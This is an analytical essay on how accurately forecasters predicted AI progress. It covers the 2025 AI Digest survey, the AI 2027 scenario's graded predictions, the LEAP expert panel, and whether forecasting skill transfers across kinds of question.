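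Forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. The organisers had told respondents that the best score was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Even if every respondent had forecast ten points higher to correct for this, the median would still have been ten points too low. Based on a few dozen written explanations from respondents, Epoch AI suspects that many did not extrapolate past scores, and that some expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Those who expected this were treating a trend-like question as partly event-like, and they were wrong about what companies would do.

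### A new model halfway through the survey

OpenAI announced its o3 model in late December 2024, while the survey was still open, and reported that o3 had solved about a quarter of the FrontierMath problems. The previous best was 2%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026), 138 of the ranked forecasters answered before the announcement and 275 after it.

The early group's median for FrontierMath was about 30 points too low, and o3 had already scored above it before the forecast year began. The later group's median was about 10 points too high. The pooled median of 40% was almost exactly right because the two groups erred in opposite directions. If the survey had closed before the o3 announcement, the FrontierMath forecast would have missed by more than the Cybench forecast did.

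The announcement probably also contributed to the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reported a score of 71.7% for o3, and some respondents reasoned from this that scores would soon approach the maximum. But Binksmith and colleagues did not count that score, because o3 had made five attempts at each problem and their rules allowed one. The best score under their rules was still only 70% in May 2025.

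Forecasters' ranks depended heavily on when they answered. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, came 41st out of 413 overall but 8th among the 138 who answered before o3.

### Revenue and public concern

The respondents did much worse on the two trend-like questions that were not about benchmarks. One was about the combined annualized revenue (a month's revenue times 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The other was about a monthly Gallup poll in which Americans name the country's most important problem. The median respondent expected 2% to name computers or advancing technology, and about 0.6% did.

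An outdated starting figure explains part of the revenue error. The survey gave the three companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using a number for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI now puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the higher figure, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

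Epoch AI suggests that respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate. They did have less data, but the survey contained enough for a better revenue forecast. It listed OpenAI's annualized revenue as $1.6 billion in December 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024. Growth at the same rate would have taken it to about $18 billion by December 2025. Anthropic's revenue had risen from $100 million to about $1 billion in fifteen months, and at that rate would have reached about $6 billion a year later. The combined forecast would have been nearly $25 billion, with an error of about $6 billion, compared with the respondents' error of $14 billion. However, OpenAI's revenue had risen only from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion between June and August 2024, so a forecaster who gave most weight to the latest figures had some reason to expect slower growth.

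On public concern, the share had been around 0.4% for most of 2024, so a no-change forecast would have missed by about 0.2 points, compared with 1.4 for the median forecast. Such small shares are hard to forecast, because 0.6% of a poll of a thousand people is only six people. But the median forecast was too high, as one would expect from people who think about AI a great deal.

Ajeya Cotra, who finished third overall, made the same two mistakes. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she forecast revenue of about $17 billion and somewhat overestimated public concern. She also overestimated every benchmark score except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before o3 was announced.

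### How often the ranges contained the result

Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. Between 35% and 39% of those who answered each question did so.

| Question | Valid ranges | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
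| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |

(The OSWorld figure may predate the correction of the result.)

When the forecasts were pooled, 81% of the ranges for benchmarks contained the result, almost exactly the intended share, compared with 65% of the ranges for revenue and public concern. The benchmark forecasts did better than those from Metaculus and Hypermind, whose forecasters had given ranges that were too narrow.

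But the table contains only seven outcomes, so it doesn't provide 906 independent tests. If all the respondents had given the same range for a question, either all or none of their ranges would have included the outcome, however good their judgment. Respondents disagreed enough with one another, and were uncertain enough, for 81% of their ranges to include what happened. This doesn't show that any one respondent's ranges would include the outcome 80% of the time over many questions.

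### OpenAI's risk levels

The four event-like questions concerned OpenAI's preparedness framework, under which the company rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. Respondents gave the probability that by the end of 2025 OpenAI would report a model with a higher rating, before safeguards, than its models had at the time.

| Area | Change | Median probability | Ruling | Brier score |
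|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | None |

The mean Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50% would score. The weapons question accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total. Epoch AI thinks respondents mainly underestimated how much language models could help people without expert training, an error that biologists and superforecasters had also made about the virology test. Nine Metaculus users gave a median of 40% on the weapons question (*Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, 2024), only a little better than the respondents.

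Three outcomes are far too few to judge the respondents' skill. If their three probabilities had been exactly right, their expected score would have been 0.23, and their actual score could have ranged from 0.12 to 0.42 depending on how the questions turned out. By the respondents' own forecasts, the chance of three "yes" rulings would have been 12% if the questions were independent. The real chance was higher because better coding skills tend to raise the ratings for both cybersecurity and autonomy. As with Metaculus's yes-or-no and numeric questions, the scores also can't be compared directly with the results on benchmarks.

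### Questions that a company decides

Each of these questions would resolve "yes" only if a model had the ability and OpenAI said so. A forecaster who saw an 80% chance that a model would have the ability, and a 75% chance that OpenAI would say so if it did, would have answered 60%. The outcome does not show which of those two estimates was good. The XPT's question about what Nick Bostrom would affirm is similar in this respect, but OpenAI also wrote the definitions for these questions and could change them.

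OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version no longer covered persuasion, so the organisers had to void that question. The cybersecurity and autonomy questions had already resolved "yes" under the old version. The weapons question was harder to resolve because OpenAI now rated biological and chemical dangers under a different heading. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues wrote that they would rule it ambiguous, but they eventually ruled it a "yes".

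The later ruling is defensible. A model could reach the old "high" level by giving anyone with basic training in a relevant field meaningful help in creating such a weapon, and Epoch AI judges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met that standard. But the ruling probably changes the result more than any difference in forecasting skill would. If the organisers had voided the question as planned, the mean Brier score would have been 0.14 instead of 0.26, and the respondents would have looked comfortably better than a coin toss. Lifland, who made the decisions on resolution, agreed to stay anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason.

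### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and develop superintelligence by the end of 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first year with what happened. For numeric predictions, the graders estimated how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast, and got about 0.65 overall. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

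The numeric forecasts varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted for the leading company. The scenario also predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June, but OpenAI did not reach that value until October.

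The total depends on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the fifteen concern computing power, which grew mostly as predicted, so the graders averaged within each category first. They argue that computing power is less informative than direct measures of what AI can do, which is reasonable. Weighting all fifteen equally would have given a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84.

The assessment also depends on which projection is used as the baseline. METR measures the length of programming task, in human working time, that models can complete 80% of the time. By the end of 2025, this length was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the project's model that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the project's original published curve, which contained an error. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, also judged the SWE-bench Verified forecast more favourably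 than the graders did. It counted a score of 82% from September 2025, which is higher than the AI Digest survey's end-of-year figure, probably because the review allowed results from several attempts.

The lowest grade, 17% of the predicted pace, was for the speed-up that AI gives to AI software research. Nobody can observe this directly, so the graders compared one estimate with another. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo says the grade is low mainly because the project's current estimate of the speed-up in early 2025 is lower than the scenario's. He thinks the speed-up has since grown at about the expected rate from that lower starting point.

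The good record on qualitative predictions is weaker evidence than the numeric grades, because much of the text is vague enough to fit several futures and the forecasters graded their own predictions. The scenario predicted that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but remain unreliable and little used as personal assistants, and the forecasters judged this accurate. They concede that a long passage on how companies train models was already true when they published it. The more specific claims did less well. For example, the scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the forecasters estimate the real gap at zero to two months.

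Neither kind of grade measures calibration, because a scenario describes one path without giving probabilities. The scenario also wasn't every author's central forecast. Lifland's median date for AI that could take over coding from the best human programmers was 2030, about three years later than in the scenario.

A later update from the project, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026), raises the estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of the change may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmarks and the computing forecasts for late 2025. The largest error is again in the forecast of public concern about AI. The update suggests that the poll may be a poor measure, because AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier. A commenter objected that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it, which is a good reason to trust the poll over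 their impressions.

The update also covers the clearest event-like prediction about a government. In the scenario, China's leaders bring the country's AI projects together by mid-2026 and prioritize acquiring computing power. The project found no sign of this and called that part of the scenario "more of a miss". A single wrong prediction is weak evidence of how well the authors forecast policy in general.

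### Forecasts for 2026

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest opened a second survey in January 2026, with questions about benchmarks, revenue, the speed-up from AI and public opinion. The questions run to the end of the year, so the organisers can't score all the forecasts yet.

Cotra has provisionally scored a separate set of ten event-like forecasts. In January she had given AI an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and a 20% chance of managing each of five harder ones, so she expected five successes in all. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews the forecasts as of 13 August. AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks: beating a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would, and solving every problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. She thought it had probably managed a third, making a simple story game. It had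 clearly not organised a wedding for 100 guests, and she could not tell whether it could run a child's birthday party, because perhaps nobody had tried. She concluded that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but acknowledged that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

The hardest forecast to resolve was whether AI could write a paper from scratch that a leading mathematics journal would publish. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with software-checked proofs, but several people told Cotra that the agents could not explain the work well enough to write the paper. She considers the prediction "beaten in spirit". Her average Brier score over all ten forecasts differs by 0.06 depending on how this one is resolved.

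## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has separate groups of experts and superforecasters to compare, unlike AI Digest's survey, which asked one crowd about both trends and events. Since June 2025, the institute has sent the same people five or six questions about once a month, and it plans to continue for at least three years. The tenth of these surveys, or "waves", closed in July 2026.

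### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the panel's first three waves. In total, 339 experts completed at least one wave: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. LEAP's comparisons rest on much larger groups than the XPT's, which sometimes had only five AI specialists on a question.

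Experts receive about $167 for each survey and superforecasters half as much, plus prizes for accuracy. Yet the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert. Differences between the groups may therefore reflect effort as well as knowledge or skill.

About 280 (7%) of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's lists of potential experts took part. Of those who answered the first wave, 28% had ties to effective altruism, twice the share among the people originally selected. Only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those selected. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups, and their main results hardly changed. This suggests that imbalances in the characteristics they measured had little effect on those results, but the weighting can't correct for unmeasured characteristics, such as a dislike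 of forecasting that correlates with unusual views about AI.

### What "few differences" means

Murphy and colleagues conclude that experts and superforecasters mostly agree. They compared the two groups on 68 forecasts where it is clear whether a higher or lower answer means faster AI progress. A statistical test detected no difference on 69% of these. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%.

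The 68 forecasts come from 14 questions, because each date and each percentile counts separately. Six of the disagreements came from a question about self-driving cars. The median expert expected them to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 8%. All the cases in which superforecasters expected more progress came from a question about new drugs. They expected drugs discovered with AI to make up 45% of the sales of recently approved drugs by 2040, while experts expected 25%.

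The share of forecasts without a detectable difference also depends on the number of people in each group. A test with 60 superforecasters will miss differences that it would detect with 1,400 members of the public. On the upper estimate of AI-discovered drug sales in 2027, for example, experts differed more from superforecasters than from the public, but only the difference from the public was statistically significant.

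A measure called Cliff's delta depends much less on group size. It takes every possible pair of one expert and one superforecaster, and subtracts the share of pairs in which the superforecaster expects more progress from the share in which the expert does. The average was 9.8 percentage points. Between experts and the public it was 16 points, although the test found a difference on 91% of those forecasts. Superforecasters were therefore closer to the experts than the public was, but by less than the test results suggest. (The 16 points understate the distance from the public, who expected more progress than experts on a fifth of the forecasts, since opposite differences cancel in the average.)

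Murphy and colleagues found even fewer differences among the four kinds of expert. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between fields (7.8%) were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists were not consistently more sceptical than computer scientists or people in the industry. The groups were small, so moderate differences could have gone undetected.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

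The experts disagreed much more with one another than with the superforecasters. On self-driving cars, the middle half of the experts' median forecasts ran from 10% to 40%, compared with 3% to 25% for the superforecasters.

Most numeric questions ask each person for a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. Murphy and colleagues fit a distribution to these answers, pool everyone's distributions and divide the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into two parts:

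Total variance = average variance of individual forecasts + variance of the individual means

The first part measures how unsure each forecaster is, and the second measures how far forecasters differ from one another. Suppose half the experts expect a benchmark score of 10% and half expect 30%, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. The average individual variance is 100. Both expected scores are 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance between forecasters is also 100. Each part therefore accounts for half the total.

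Across LEAP's numeric questions, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts, and disagreement between experts accounted for 51%. The exact split depends on the shape of the fitted distributions, especially in their tails, where the three answers provide no information. Among the public, individual uncertainty accounted for 37%, so members of the public disagreed more than experts did, relative to the uncertainty they expressed.

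### The question about rapid progress

Another early finding attracted criticism. The institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant; in the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The first version of the report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but the institute had asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the best match for what had happened.

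The blogger titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* why the answers can differ. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it does not. On average, she expects a share of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. The institute scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is 26%, not the 20% she believes. Under absolute error, it would be the median outcome, 10%.

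At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, since the description of the scenarios ran to more than three pages. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report and made the same change in its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. It defended the question itself, arguing that forecasts of the panel's votes can be scored, while people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. titotal accepts this but recommends also asking directly for each person's probability. That would have solved the problem with little extra effort. The institute is right that its other findings do not depend on this question.

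Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected to the slow scenario, which includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Metaculus users did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Respondents could still choose "slow" as the best match for a world with less progress than that. But the objection matters for later waves, which ask people to assume slow or rapid progress, because LEAP's slow scenario still includes improvements in AI.

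### Benchmarks that moved faster than the forecasts

In late 2025, LEAP asked about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one quarter of 2025. Because the question is about the highest score, the Forecasting Research Institute will resolve the 2026 forecast at 33% or more.

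The size of this error is less certain than it looks. A commenter under the institute's summary pointed out that the problem set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run has about a 5% chance of solving at least five out of 15. If ten such models took the test and their results were independent, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of them did so. Forecasters should have allowed for this, because the best score depends on luck as well as ability.

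The forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon, the length of programming task that models complete 80% of the time, also seem too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the horizon was 1.5 hours when Wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

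Extrapolating the trend would have given a higher forecast. Murphy and colleagues thought that METR's horizons were probably growing between fourfold and tenfold a year. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would reach 4 to 7.5 hours by the end of December. Both groups' medians imply growth of only about 3.3-fold a year. Both were therefore below the trend, which a reader could not have told from their agreement.

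METR's later results do not yet show how far off the forecasts will be. METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but does not consider the figures robust. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) warns that METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The Mythos preview had already reached that limit at the easier standard of 50% success. LEAP also asked when the horizon at 80% success would reach eight hours, and superforecasters answered 2028 and experts 2030. METR may need longer tasks before anyone can tell which group was closer.

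The experts' clearest miss is on FrontierMath. In 2025 the best model solved 19% of the problems in its three easier tiers, and the median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the news site QbitAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the harder fourth tier in September 2026. LEAP asked only about the easier tiers, but a model that solves nearly all the hardest problems should easily pass 75% on those. Epoch AI had corrected errors in many FrontierMath problems by then, which probably made high scores easier to reach.

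The experts may also have been too cautious about a related event. They gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. If the solution that OpenAI shared in September 2026 is correct, this forecast will have a Brier score of 0.64.

### When forecasters doubt the yardstick

In Wave 5, respondents forecast when AI systems would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. On its blog, the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group.

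Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that this left out their reasons. Many superforecasters thought the test would make an early win for AI too easy. It compares new systems with human forecasts from 2024 on different questions, and it includes many questions about weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgment. One respondent added that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by luck, the same problem as with LiveCodeBench Pro.

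Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the matter. Its criticism leaves the median date unchanged but shows that forecasters can give an early date without having great confidence in AI. Two groups could give the same date and still disagree about whether it matters.

### Trends outside benchmarks

Most of LEAP's forecasts for the wider economy have not yet resolved. In several, the experts expect recent trends to slow. For example, FBI figures show that losses from cyber-enabled crime in the United States roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion. Growth at the same rate would bring them to about $87 billion by 2031. The median expert expected $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, both below the extrapolated figure.

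Experts also expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. Murphy and colleagues point out that this forecast does not show how much of the slowdown experts attribute to AI. To find out, the institute planned to ask for employment forecasts that assume slow, moderate or rapid AI progress.

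For some questions, the starting figure was uncertain. LEAP told its panellists that generative AI assisted 2% of US working hours, and the median expert predicted 18% by 2030. A later version of the underlying study estimated the starting share at 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Someone who expected the share to grow ninefold would have answered 18% starting from the old figure and 37% starting from the new midpoint. AI Digest's respondents also had an uncertain starting figure for company revenue.

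The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes Wave 10, held in June and July 2026. The median expert expected rich economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. But in most scenarios, forecasters expected little change in average life satisfaction around the world, which has barely moved in over a decade. They expected it to rise from 5.44 on a ten-point scale in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040.

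### Major accidents and government restrictions

Wave 9, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked mostly event-like questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Unusually, superforecasters saw more danger than experts, but the difference was small (an odds ratio of 1.4). Panellists most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

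In the same wave, the median forecast in both groups was a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. According to the common summary, the groups should disagree on this sort of question.

However, a median of 50% is weak evidence of a shared view. Some people answer 50% when they have no idea, and a group split between 20% and 80% can have the same median as one in which everyone answers 50%. We also can't use the question to tell which group's median is more accurate, since both medians will have a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens.

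The median expert gave a 25% chance that the initial release of an AI model would be restricted by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided that the directive did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. If the question had also covered later restrictions made on safety grounds, the directive could have resolved it "yes", and the median forecast would then have had a Brier score of 0.56.

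The ruling follows the question's wording, but leaving the question open could mislead someone who wants to know whether governments will limit access to powerful models. Forecasters who expected a late date had argued that governments usually regulate a model's use rather than its release. The directive fits their argument, though it came much sooner than their dates would suggest. Those who expected an early date had pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which did not count either, because no government had ordered it.

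### Agreement on trends and on events

The table compares the two groups' medians on questions from several waves. The type labels were not part of the surveys.

| Question | Type | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | Trend-like | 20% | 8% |
| Share of new-drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | Trend-like | 25% | 45% |
| Capacity of very large data centres, end of 2030 | Trend-like | 92 GW | 86 GW |
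| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Trend-like | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | Mixed | 2030 | 2028 |
| Three companies with five or fewer employees are each worth $10 billion | Event-like | 2032 | 2033 |
| Major AI-driven harm event by 2050 | Event-like | 62% | 70% |
| Government restricts an AI release by 2030 | Event-like | 50% | 50% |

The groups differ most on two trend-like questions about adoption and are close on all three event-like ones, contrary to the common summary that forecasters agree more on trend-like questions. However, the institute chose which results to highlight, and the questions are too few and too varied to show that the reverse is generally true. Familiarity may explain the pattern better than question type. Both groups could look up METR's past results, while self-driving cars had provided only 0.27% of ride-hailing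 trips in late 2024, so small differences in the assumed growth rate lead to very different forecasts for 2030.

### Whether the gap on catastrophe has closed

Wave 9 included a question about global catastrophe, a subject that none of the event-like questions in the table covers. It used the XPT's threshold of more than 10% of people dying within five years. The median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 risk is more than twelve times as high.

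In 2022 the XPT's AI specialists gave such a catastrophe a 12% chance by 2100, and its superforecasters gave it 2.13%. LEAP's experts gave nearly the superforecasters' figure if AI progress is slow, and nearly the specialists' figure if it is rapid. An expert who held both median views and thought moderate progress possible would give an overall probability between the two. That would be lower than the XPT specialists' figure, but LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists, so the difference does not necessarily mean that anyone has become less worried.

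The institute's summary gives these medians for experts but not for superforecasters under the same assumptions, so readers cannot tell from it whether the gap between the two groups has narrowed.

Experts and superforecasters moved closer between 2025 and 2026 on how much AI will matter. In both years, LEAP participants rated AI's effect on society by 2040 against that of earlier technologies, on a scale where electricity is 8 and the rise of humans is 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the difference between them fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Changes in the panel or the wording can't explain this result, because the same people answered the same question.

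Experts and superforecasters also gave similar dates for artificial general intelligence. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that it exists. If they do, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. (An expert with the median views would not consider such agreement more likely than not until about 2057, because of the 20% chance that it does not happen this century.) The XPT's superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than its AI specialists did, although that question used a different definition.

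Forecasters can agree more closely on dates and still disagree about the risk of catastrophe. In the XPT, most of the gap between the two groups' extinction estimates remained when both assumed that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The agreement about a major harm event is also weak evidence of agreement about catastrophe, because its threshold of 50 deaths is more than ten million times lower than a tenth of humanity. Accidents and cyberattacks provide precedents for the smaller event, and forecasters can agree on how often those happen and still disagree about whether AI could kill hundreds of millions of people.

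## Whether accuracy on one kind of question carries over to another

Nobody can yet score forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100, so people often decide which ones to believe by looking at how accurate the forecasters were on questions that have resolved. This makes sense only if people who are accurate on one kind of question tend to be accurate on another.

### What would count as transfer

Suppose that a group of people answer two sets of questions. Skill transfers between the sets if people's scores on one correlate positively with their scores on the other. The size of the correlation, r, matters too. If the scores follow bell curves, whichever of two people did better on one set has this chance of also doing better on the other:

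Chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Suppose one of two forecasters has the better record on one kind of question. If accuracy on that kind is uncorrelated with accuracy on another, this forecaster has a 50% chance of doing better on the other kind too. The chance rises to 60% at a correlation of 0.3 and to 73% at 0.65, the year-to-year correlation for the Good Judgment Project's political forecasters. Even with moderate transfer, the forecaster with the worse record would often do better on the new questions.

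Two sets of questions may differ in topic, time horizon or type. Skill transfers across topics if people who forecast elections well also forecast AI well, and across horizons if people who are accurate about the next few months are also accurate about the next few decades. It transfers across types if people who predict benchmark scores well can also predict whether a government will ban a kind of AI model.

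Anyone who uses the accuracy of benchmark forecasts to judge forecasts of human extinction by 2100 is assuming that accuracy carries over from short-term to long-term questions and from trend-like to event-like ones. Trusting superforecasters about extinction because of their record on politics also requires assuming that accuracy carries over to a different topic and a longer horizon, and from ordinary political events to one that has never happened.

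### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute divided XPT participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 resolved short-run questions and compared the quarters' median estimates of several risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

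The test could have missed a weak relationship. With at most 169 participants, a correlation must exceed about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant. Scores on 38 questions also partly reflect luck, which weakens any measured correlation. If luck accounted for half the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14.

The accuracy score also combined AI with other subjects. Participants who expected fast technical progress everywhere would have done well on the AI benchmarks and badly on climate technology, and these results would partly cancel out in their scores. Accuracy on AI questions alone might correlate with estimates of AI risk, since the domain experts were more accurate than superforecasters on the four AI results and AI specialists gave higher estimates. But four closely related results are too few to measure individual skill.

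More fundamentally, the analysis compares forecasters' accuracy with their estimates for 2100, because nobody knows which of those estimates are accurate. The correlation could be zero even if skill transferred perfectly. Suppose the best possible estimate of extinction risk is 1%. Skilled forecasters would answer close to 1%, while unskilled ones might answer anything from 0.01% to 20%. Both groups could still have a median of 1%, in which case accuracy would not correlate with the size of the estimate. Transfer would narrow the range of estimates among accurate forecasters, but the correlation does not measure that range.

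A correlation could also appear even if accuracy did not carry over. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, so a habit of giving low probabilities would have both improved a participant's score and lowered her extinction estimate.

The result is still evidence against claims that better forecasters are either more sceptical of the risk or more worried about it. It also weakens the case for the low risk estimates given by participants who were good at reciprocal scoring, which means predicting other people's answers. If that skill reflected better general judgment, one would expect participants who forecast real outcomes accurately to give low estimates too, but they did not.

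AI Digest's survey for 2025 allows a similar comparison within a single topic. Epoch AI divided the respondents by whether they expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014 on the five benchmarks, and those who expected it later had a mean score of +0.059. Higher scores are better, but the difference is very small compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

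The groups had similar scores even though their forecasts differed. Respondents with early dates tended to predict higher benchmark scores. This helped them on some benchmarks, such as Cybench, where the median forecast was too low, and hurt them on SWE-bench Verified, where it was too high. All respondents were scored on the same five results, so if AI had progressed a little faster in 2025, those with early dates might have been more accurate than the others. The statistical test does not account for this.

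Epoch AI notes that people can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to arrive late, because they doubt that benchmarks measure the abilities that matter. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has publicly argued that human-level AI is decades away, and this doubt is a large part of his disagreement with Eli Lifland. A perfect record of forecasting benchmark scores would not show which of them is right about the date.

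### Why rare events teach slowly

Suppose we could test extinction forecasts on a long series of independent events. One forecaster gives each event a 3% chance, the XPT AI specialists' median for extinction by 2100, and another gives each 0.38%, the superforecasters' median. How many events must we observe before the evidence favours the more accurate forecaster by 20 to 1? Someone who began with no preference between the two would then be about 95% sure which was more accurate.

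Each time an event happens, the evidence favours the 3% forecaster by 3/0.38, or 7.9 to 1. Each time one does not happen, it favours the 0.38% forecaster by 99.62/97, or only 1.03 to 1. Multiplying these ratios is the same as adding their logarithms. If p is the true rate and q is the other forecaster's probability, the average evidence from one question in favour of the forecaster who is right is

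Evidence per question = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If the true rate is 3%, each question adds on average 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.0038) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.9962) = 0.0620 − 0.0259 = 0.0361 to the log of the likelihood ratio favoring 3% over 0.38%. The target of 20 to 1 is ln 20 = 2.996 on the same scale, and dividing 2.996 by 0.0361 gives 83 questions.

If the true rate is 0.38%, the evidence per question is 0.0038 × ln(0.0038/0.03) + 0.9962 × ln(0.9962/0.97) = −0.0079 + 0.0266 = 0.0187. Dividing 2.996 by 0.0187 gives 160 questions. Showing that the lower forecast is right takes more questions because nearly all the evidence comes from events that do not happen, and each of these adds very little.

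These are averages, and the result of any particular series depends heavily on luck. This is what could happen over 83 questions if the true rate is 3%:

| Events that happen | Chance | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | The 0.38% forecast, by 9 to 1 |
| One | 20% | Neither, to any useful extent |
| Two | 26% | The 3% forecast, by 7 to 1 |
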